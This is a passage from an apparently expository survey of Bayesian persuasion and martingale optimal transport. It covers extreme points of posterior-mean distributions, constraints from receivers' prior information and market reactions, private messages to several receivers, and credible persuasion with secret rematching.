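Wang shows with an example that the boundary assumption matters. The prior puts 1/5 on a uniform distribution over the unit square and 1/5 on the midpoint of each edge. G puts 3/5 on the centre of the square and 1/10 on each of the four midpoints. The cells are the inside of the square and the four single points, and each has one mean, so the means in every cell are affinely independent. But G is not an extreme point, because it is an even mixture of no disclosure, which puts everything at the centre, and a signal that reveals the midpoints and pools the rest, which puts 1/5 on each of the five means. Both signals have the same single mean inside the square, but they pool different amounts of prior mass there. When boundaries have prior probability zero, this amount is fixed.

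Affine independence is still necessary without the assumption. Wang proves this by moving each state a random fraction of the way towards its posterior mean. This gives a distribution between G and F in convex order that puts no mass on the boundary, so the earlier proof applies. Wang describes the main theorem as a conditional answer to Dworczak and Kolotilin's question, but the bound requires only that affine independence be necessary. If the payoff is bounded and upper semicontinuous, some optimal G is an extreme point, so it has at most d + 1 means in almost every cell of dimension d, even if the boundaries have positive mass.

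A prior with a density gives zero probability to the boundary of any one convex set, but there may be uncountably many cells, and their boundaries together could have positive probability. On the line, the assumption always holds for such a prior because there are at most countably many intervals. In the plane, Wang proves that it holds whenever the union of the boundaries is measurable. Only countably many cells are two-dimensional, since each of these contains a point with rational coordinates, so only the segments remain to be checked. Suppose the endpoints of a family of disjoint segments filled a positive area, and we slid each endpoint a short distance t along its segment. Because the segments cannot cross, the area of the new set would be at least a fixed fraction of the area of the old one. But the new set would lie outside the old one and within distance t of it, and the area of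 that region falls to zero as t does, which is a contradiction.

This argument fails in three or more dimensions. In 1971, Larman constructed a family of disjoint line segments whose endpoints have positive volume. Wang uses it to build a partition into convex cells that violates the assumption, but it is not known whether such a partition can arise from any G and F in convex order. Wang also leaves open which conditions on the prior and the payoff would guarantee the assumption. The assumption does hold when the boundaries, apart from the edge of the state space, are the points where some convex function has a kink, because those points always have volume zero.

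Boundaries also cause problems for duality. For any convex f on the line, the average of f(ω) − f(x) is the same under every martingale coupling of G and F, even if the averages of f(ω) and f(x) are both infinite. Beiglböck, Hasenbichler and Pammer (2026), in *Bass martingales need not stretch*, show that this fails in every dimension two or higher. They construct a G and F with a single irreducible component for which this average is 0 under one coupling and positive under another. An upper bound on a payoff that uses such an f as a dual variable can therefore depend on the coupling, in which case it does not prove that a coupling is optimal. In the problem they study, this does not happen if G is supported on a closed set strictly inside the region that F spans.

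### Extreme points that are not optimal

An extreme point need not be optimal for a given payoff. For any prior, full disclosure and no disclosure both induce extreme points, but on the unit square both earn the platform less than revealing the sum of value and commission. We can work out the cells only after choosing a G, so they do not help the sender find the best signal. To show that a signal is optimal, we still have to compare payoffs or find a price function.

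According to Kleiner and colleagues, when the receiver has finitely many actions and v is Lipschitz, some optimal signal divides the states into convex regions and achieves the concave closure of v within each, as if the average of the states there were the only constraint. The sender still has to find these regions. The buyer with an outside option worth 0.7 illustrates the idea, although that payoff has a jump and so is not Lipschitz. The concave closure over all values overstates sales. If we split the values at 0.4, the closure at the mean is 0 in the lower region and 1 in the upper one, which gives the correct 60 percent.

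On the line, every bi-pooling distribution is the unique optimum for some continuous payoff. In higher dimensions, some extreme points are not the unique optimum for any Lipschitz payoff. In an example by Kleiner and colleagues, the state is uniform on a rectangle of width 2 and height 1. The signal pools the right half at its centre, (1.5, 0.5), and the lower left quarter at its centre, (0.5, 0.25). It splits the upper left quarter between posterior means at (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.8). The resulting distribution of posterior means, G, is an extreme point with one mean in each of two cells and two in the third.

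If this signal is optimal for some Lipschitz payoff, the price function must be linear on each of the three pieces. The right half is a single piece, so the price function has a constant slope along the line separating the two halves. Both left-hand pieces meet this line, so the price function has the same vertical slope on each. It also agrees along the edge they share, so it is linear on the whole left half. The payoff equals the price at the three means there, which lie on a vertical line. The sender can therefore do equally well with another signal that moves a little probability from the means at 0.25 and 0.8 to the one at 0.7.

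Kleiner and colleagues characterise the distributions with finitely many means that are the unique optimum for some Lipschitz payoff. Their condition uses a power diagram, which divides space among points called sites. Each site has a weight, and a state belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance minus weight. The pieces on which a convex, piecewise linear price function is linear always form such a diagram. G qualifies exactly when, for some power diagram, it is the only distribution supported on its means that is below F in convex order within every piece. Neither they nor Wang has a full characterisation for infinitely many means, and Wang asks which extreme points are the unique optimum for payoffs that make economic sense.

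## What if there are extra constraints, several receivers or limited commitment?

So far, the transport problem has had two constraints, the prior distribution of the state and the martingale condition. These suit a sender who commits to a signal and a receiver who knows only the prior. If the receiver already has information, or a market reacts to the signal, the problem needs another constraint. With several receivers or weaker commitment, ordinary optimal transport fits better.

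### A receiver who already knows something

Let x₀ be the receiver's posterior mean before the sender's message, and G₀ its distribution. The sender can add to what the receiver knows but can't make the receiver forget, so the final distribution G must be at least as spread out as G₀. Sorokin calls the resulting bounds the two-sided plausibility constraints:

G₀ is below G in convex order, and G is below F in convex order.

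By Strassen's theorem, the first bound gives a martingale coupling of x₀ with x, and the second gives one of x with ω. These couplings do not establish that the sender can induce every G between the bounds, because chaining them produces a joint distribution of x₀ and ω that may differ from the one fixed by the receiver's initial information.

In Sorokin's example, the state is uniform between 0 and 1. The receiver initially sees L if the state is below 0.4, H if it is above 0.6, and either one with equal probability in between, so the initial means are 0.26 and 0.74. Suppose the sender wants final means of 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability. The upper bound holds because announcing which half contains the state would give an uninformed receiver these means. The lower bound holds because 0.26 is the average of 0.25 and 0.75 with weights 0.98 and 0.02. But the sender can't achieve these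 final means. A receiver who saw L knows that the state is at most 0.6, so no message can raise their mean to 0.75. Their final mean would always have to be 0.25, yet it must average 0.26. The chained coupling fails because it gives a receiver who saw L a 1.6 percent chance of a state above 0.6, which is impossible.

Sorokin proves that, if the prior has a positive density, every G between the bounds is feasible exactly when the receiver's initial information comes from a monotone partition into intervals and single points. With such a partition, G₀ and F have only one martingale coupling, so the chain has to reproduce the receiver's initial information. The proof of the converse uses a G that pools one short interval of states at its prior mean and reveals every other state. Any receiver who can get the pooling message must agree with the prior about the mean of that interval. If this holds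 for every short interval that the bounds allow the sender to pool, the initial information must be a partition into intervals.

For other kinds of information, the infeasible distributions are not isolated. In the example, mixing the infeasible G with any other distribution between the bounds gives another infeasible distribution if the other has a weight below 3/175, or about 1.7 percent.

So the extra constraint is the whole joint distribution of x₀ and ω, and convex order alone no longer describes what the sender can do. If the sender has payoff v(x) and sees the receiver's information, they can avoid this difficulty by treating each initial belief as a prior and solving a separate mean persuasion problem for it. Suppose the sender in the example gets 1 if the final mean is exactly 0.25 or 0.75. For receivers who saw L, the best signal reveals states above about 0.57 and pools the rest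 at 0.25. With the mirror-image signal for receivers who saw H, the sender earns about 0.97. Optimising over all G between the bounds would give 1, an upper bound that the sender cannot achieve.

Solving belief by belief doesn't work if the payoff depends on the whole distribution G, as a seller's revenue does in a second-price auction. The exact case of the theorem is useful for such problems. With three bidders who initially know nothing about their valuations, Sorokin's optimal symmetric rule reveals the lowest quarter of valuations and pools the rest. If bidders already know whether their valuation is in the top quarter, the seller tells those in the top quarter nothing more. Among the other three-quarters of valuations, the seller reveals the lower half and pools the upper half.

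The two bounds can also represent a regulator's minimum and maximum for how informative a disclosure may be. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) studies this problem for payoffs that would make upper censorship optimal without the bounds. In that setting, a stricter requirement changes both the censorship cutoff and what the sender reveals above it. The feasible distributions are exactly those between the bounds because the sender designs all of the receiver's information. If the regulator instead prescribed a particular test, the test result would become the receiver's initial information, and some distributions between the bounds could become infeasible.

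### A market price that reacts to the signal

Sellers of used cars or freelance work know the quality of what they offer, so buyers can learn about quality from who chooses to sell. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras study a designer who commits to a public signal about quality in such a market. A seller of quality ω has cost c(ω), which rises with quality. Buyers compete, so the price equals the average quality of what is on sale. Only sellers whose cost is at most the price will sell, so the price may differ from the posterior mean x induced by the signal.

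For example, suppose three-quarters of sellers have quality 0 and cost 1/8, and the rest have quality 1 and cost 1/2. If a message has mean quality 1/8, the good sellers refuse to sell at that price. Only bad sellers remain, so the price falls to 0 and nobody trades. If the designer revealed the good sellers instead, they could sell at a price of 1. So the designer loses nothing by using only signals for which every seller who shares a message is willing to sell at its mean. A seller whose cost exceeds their quality can also be revealed, and then doesn't trade. This adds a constraint to the martingale problem: apart from these revealed sellers, π must give probability zero to pairs (x, ω) in which the seller would refuse x.

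An example with an explicit solution shows the effect of the constraint. Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, let c(ω) = (1 + ω)/3, and suppose the designer wants as many trades as possible. Costs are below quality for sellers above 1/2 and above quality for the rest. If the designer reveals everything, half the sellers trade. If the designer reveals nothing, nobody does, because at any price the average quality of the willing sellers is below the price. Without the new constraint, the problem would be mean persuasion with v(x) = 1 for x of at least 1/2, and pooling everyone at 1/2 would give a value of 1. But sellers above 1/2 have costs above 1/2 and would leave the market.

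The best signal reveals the sellers with quality below 1/6, who do not trade, and pairs the other five-sixths, who do. For each s between 0 and 1, it pools quality 1/2 − s/3 with quality 1/2 + s/2 in the ratio 2 to 3. The mean of this pair is 1/2 + s/6, which equals the better seller's cost.

To prove that this is optimal, let the price of a state be 0 below 1/6, 1 − s^(2/3) for quality 1/2 − s/3, and 1 + (2/3)s^(2/3) for quality 1/2 + s/2. These prices average 1 in each pair and so 5/6 overall. Let the martingale multiplier be q = 2/s^(1/3) at the mean 1/2 + s/6. The dual inequality then requires the price of quality 1/2 + r/2 to be at least

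1 + (r − s/3)/s^(1/3)

for every s at which this seller can be pooled. The expression grows without limit as s falls to 0, so no finite price could satisfy the inequality for every s. But the seller rejects any mean with s below r. For larger s the expression falls, so its highest allowed value is 1 + (2/3)r^(2/3), which is the price. For the worse sellers the inequality holds at every s above 0. (A mean of exactly 1/2 can come only from the state 1/2, which has probability zero, and q = 2 works for means above 2/3.) A seller of quality 1 has a price of 5/3, because each one makes their own trade and supports two-thirds of a seller of quality 1/6.

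Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras prove that this pattern is the unique optimum for general cost functions that cross the line c(ω) = ω once, as long as the designer doesn't value trade by low types too much more than trade by high ones. Each pool contains only one efficient type because the pool's mean should equal the cost of its best seller. If the mean were higher, the pool could include more bad sellers. The best sellers support the worst ones who trade, for the same reason as the strongest banks in Goldstein and Leitner's stress tests.

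A designer who particularly wants the lowest types to trade, such as a policymaker trying to extend credit to the riskiest borrowers, may instead pool the lowest sellers, reveal an intermediate group and pool those just below the crossing point. If only low-quality sellers have gains from trade, full disclosure is best, because a high-quality seller pooled with them would get a price below the seller's own quality, which is already below the seller's cost.

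The theorem of Kolotilin and colleagues on nested pairs does not cover this market, because the designer's payoff jumps and some pairs are forbidden. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras therefore derive the pairs from complementary slackness and then construct dual prices to confirm that the pairs are optimal. Forbidden pairs require a similar construction when both marginals are fixed. *A one-sided constrained martingale transport between two uniform laws* (2026) adds a limit on how far the later price can fall below the earlier one. A known duality theorem rules out a duality gap in that problem but does not guarantee that optimal dual prices exist, so the proof constructs them for smooth costs.

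### Private messages to several receivers

If all receivers see the same message, the sender in effect faces one receiver. Private messages are harder because beliefs that are Bayes plausible for each receiver separately may not be possible jointly. Suppose two states are equally likely, and each of two receivers ends up 90% confident in one state half the time and 90% confident in the other state half the time. Whenever they disagree, one of them favors the wrong state. Each receiver does so only a tenth of the time, so they can disagree at most a fifth of the time. Bayes plausibility for each receiver alone would allow them to disagree every time.

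Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy show in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* that the difficulty disappears if we look at each state separately. Let τᵢ be the distribution of receiver i's belief. As in the Splitting Lemma, this receiver holds belief β in state ω with probability

τᵢ(β) β(ω) / F(ω).

After choosing every τᵢ so that it averages to F, the sender can correlate the receivers' beliefs in any way within each state by using the beliefs themselves as messages. Each receiver sees only their own message, and correlating it with the others doesn't change how it relates to the state.

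For each state, the sender therefore solves an ordinary transport problem that couples the beliefs of different receivers, rather than beliefs with states. No martingale condition applies to these couplings. The problems are linked only through their marginals, because each τᵢ determines the distribution of receiver i's beliefs in every state. If receivers are alike and the sender gains more from one receiver's optimism when the others are also optimistic, the best coupling gives everyone the same belief. The sender can then use public messages, and the concave closure again gives the optimal value.

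With several receivers, the concave closure over their beliefs doesn't generally give the sender's value. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the sender gets 1 if two receivers are certain of different states and 0 otherwise. The concave closure over pairs of beliefs is 1 at the prior, but the true value is 0, because two receivers who are both certain must agree.

The dual has a price p(ω) for each state and a function φᵢ(β, ω) for each receiver. It is to

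minimise Σ F(ω) p(ω), subject to p(ω) + Σᵢ φᵢ(βᵢ, ω) ≥ V(β₁, …, βₙ, ω) for all beliefs and states,

where Σ_ω β(ω) φᵢ(β, ω) = 0 for every belief β and receiver i. A receiver with belief β is right about the odds of each state, so φᵢ averages to zero under every signal, just as q(x)(ω − x) did. This gives the upper bound. With one receiver, we can average the inequality under β, and φ vanishes, which leaves Dworczak and Kolotilin's dual. With two receivers who hold different beliefs, no single average removes both functions. If V is continuous in beliefs, optimal dual variables exist.

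In one of the paper's examples, a retailer knows whether an antique is worth $100 or nothing, which are equally likely. The owner will sell it for the value they expect, and a buyer will pay the value they expect. The retailer buys and resells it whenever the buyer expects a higher value than the owner does. The retailer earns nothing by telling both of them the truth or by telling neither. If the retailer tells only the owner, the owner gives up a worthless antique for nothing and the buyer pays $50 for it. The antique is worthless half the time, so the average profit is $25. Telling only the buyer earns the same, because the buyer pays $100 for a valuable antique that the owner sells for $50.

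To prove that $25 is the maximum, note that the profit as a share of $100 is half the distance between the two beliefs plus half their difference. The difference averages to zero, so the retailer should maximise the average distance. Let tᵢ be the probability that receiver i gives to the true state. The distance is then |t₁ − t₂|. Set p = 1/2 in both states and, for both receivers,

φ = 1/2 − t if t is at most 1/2, and φ = −(1 − t)(2t − 1)/(2t) otherwise.

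A receiver whose belief in the likelier state is b has t = b with probability b and t = 1 − b otherwise, so φ averages to zero. If t₁ is below 1/2 and t₂ is above it, the slack in the dual inequality is (1 − t₂)/(2t₂), which is never negative. The inequality also holds when t₁ and t₂ are on the same side of 1/2. The average distance is therefore at most 1/2, and the profit is at most $25. The slack is zero only if one receiver knows the true state, so every optimal scheme fully informs one receiver and leaves the other's belief at 1/2.

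The example assumes that neither side learns from the retailer's willingness to trade. A buyer who knew that the owner had been told the truth would refuse to pay $50, because the owner would sell the antique at a low price only if it were worthless.

### Secretly rematching states and messages

The last assumption to relax is that the sender follows the promised signal. For example, outsiders often can't check how a school turns ability into grades, though they can see how many A's it gives. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) studies a sender who can secretly change which states get which messages, as long as the frequency of each message stays the same. A signal is credible if the sender can't gain from any such change when the receiver keeps interpreting the messages as before.

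In their example, 30 percent of a dealer's cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is good with probability at least 0.5. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With commitment, the best policy is the same as the prosecutor's, passing all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones. Then 60 percent of the cars pass, and the dealer earns 1.2 per car. But the dealer can secretly fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place. The pass rate is still 60 percent, so buyers buy every car that passes, and the dealer also keeps the good cars, earning 1.5 per car. No car can be sold under any credible policy. The cars that get a message leading to a sale must include a larger share of good ones than the cars that get some other message, which doesn't lead to a sale. The dealer would therefore always gain by swapping good cars from the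 first group with bad cars from the second.

A school that gets 2 for placing a good student and 1 for placing a weak one has no such temptation. With the same proportions, it earns 0.9 per student under the promised policy and would earn 0.6 by passing only weak students.

A sender choosing a deviation solves an ordinary transport problem with both marginals fixed. The prior fixes the distribution of states, and the published frequencies fix the distribution of messages. The martingale condition doesn't constrain deviations, because a receiver who doesn't notice the change doesn't update on it. It still constrains the promised signal, which the receiver must be willing to follow. When the receiver acts on the mean, a credible signal is therefore a martingale coupling that is also the sender's best coupling of the same G and F, even when non-martingale couplings are allowed.

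Lin and Liu prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the second requirement is equivalent to cyclical monotonicity, which means that no reassignment of actions around a cycle of states raises the sender's payoff. By Kantorovich's duality theorem for ordinary transport, a signal is therefore credible exactly when we can put a fee on each message such that a sender who paid the fees would choose, in every state, only the messages that the signal assigns to that state. The dealer's bad cars get both messages, so the fee for "pass" would have to be exactly 2 higher than the fee for "fail". But good cars always pass, so it can be at most 1 higher, and no fees work. For the school, a difference of 1 works. These fees are the function φ(x), which dropped out of the persuasion dual when G was free. Here the multiplier q drops out instead.

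If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, rematching never changes the payoff, so every signal is credible. The prosecutor would need to commit only to the share of tests that return g.

This does not extend to every payoff that we reduced to mean persuasion. The reduction replaced b(x)ω with b(x)x by using the martingale condition, which a secret deviation need not satisfy. For example, the platform that earned commissions has payoff x₁ω₂, the probability of a sale times the true commission, which we wrote as x₁x₂. Its best signal revealed the sum of value and commission and gave it a payoff of 0.292. If consumers still trust the messages, the platform can raise its payoff to about 0.308 by secretly assigning the most encouraging messages to the products with the highest commissions.

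The platform has no useful credible signal in that example. To remove the temptation, a signal would have to rank products by commission, so that x₁ depended only on ω₂. Value and commission are independent, so a message based only on commission leaves the expected value at 1/2. The platform earns 0.25, the same as if it revealed nothing.

Lin and Liu's general results depend on whether sender and receiver want higher actions in the same states. If the sender gains more from a higher action in higher states while the receiver's gain never rises with the state, no credible signal changes the receiver's action. If both gain more from a higher action in higher states and the receiver has only two actions, the sender loses nothing from the weaker form of commitment. With more than two actions, the sender can lose even when both gain more in higher states. In one of their examples, full commitment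 would help the sender, but the best signal must mix good and bad states under two different actions. The sender would then swap good states under the lower action with bad states under the higher one, so no credible signal does better than revealing nothing.

They also apply credibility to a lemons market in which every car is worth more to buyers than to its seller. With full commitment, the seller would reveal every car's quality and sell them all. Without full commitment, no credible signal earns the seller more than the best outcome with no disclosure. A signal isn't credible if one message leads to trade in better cars than another, because the seller could keep some of the best cars sold under the first message and replace them with slightly worse cars left unsold under the second.
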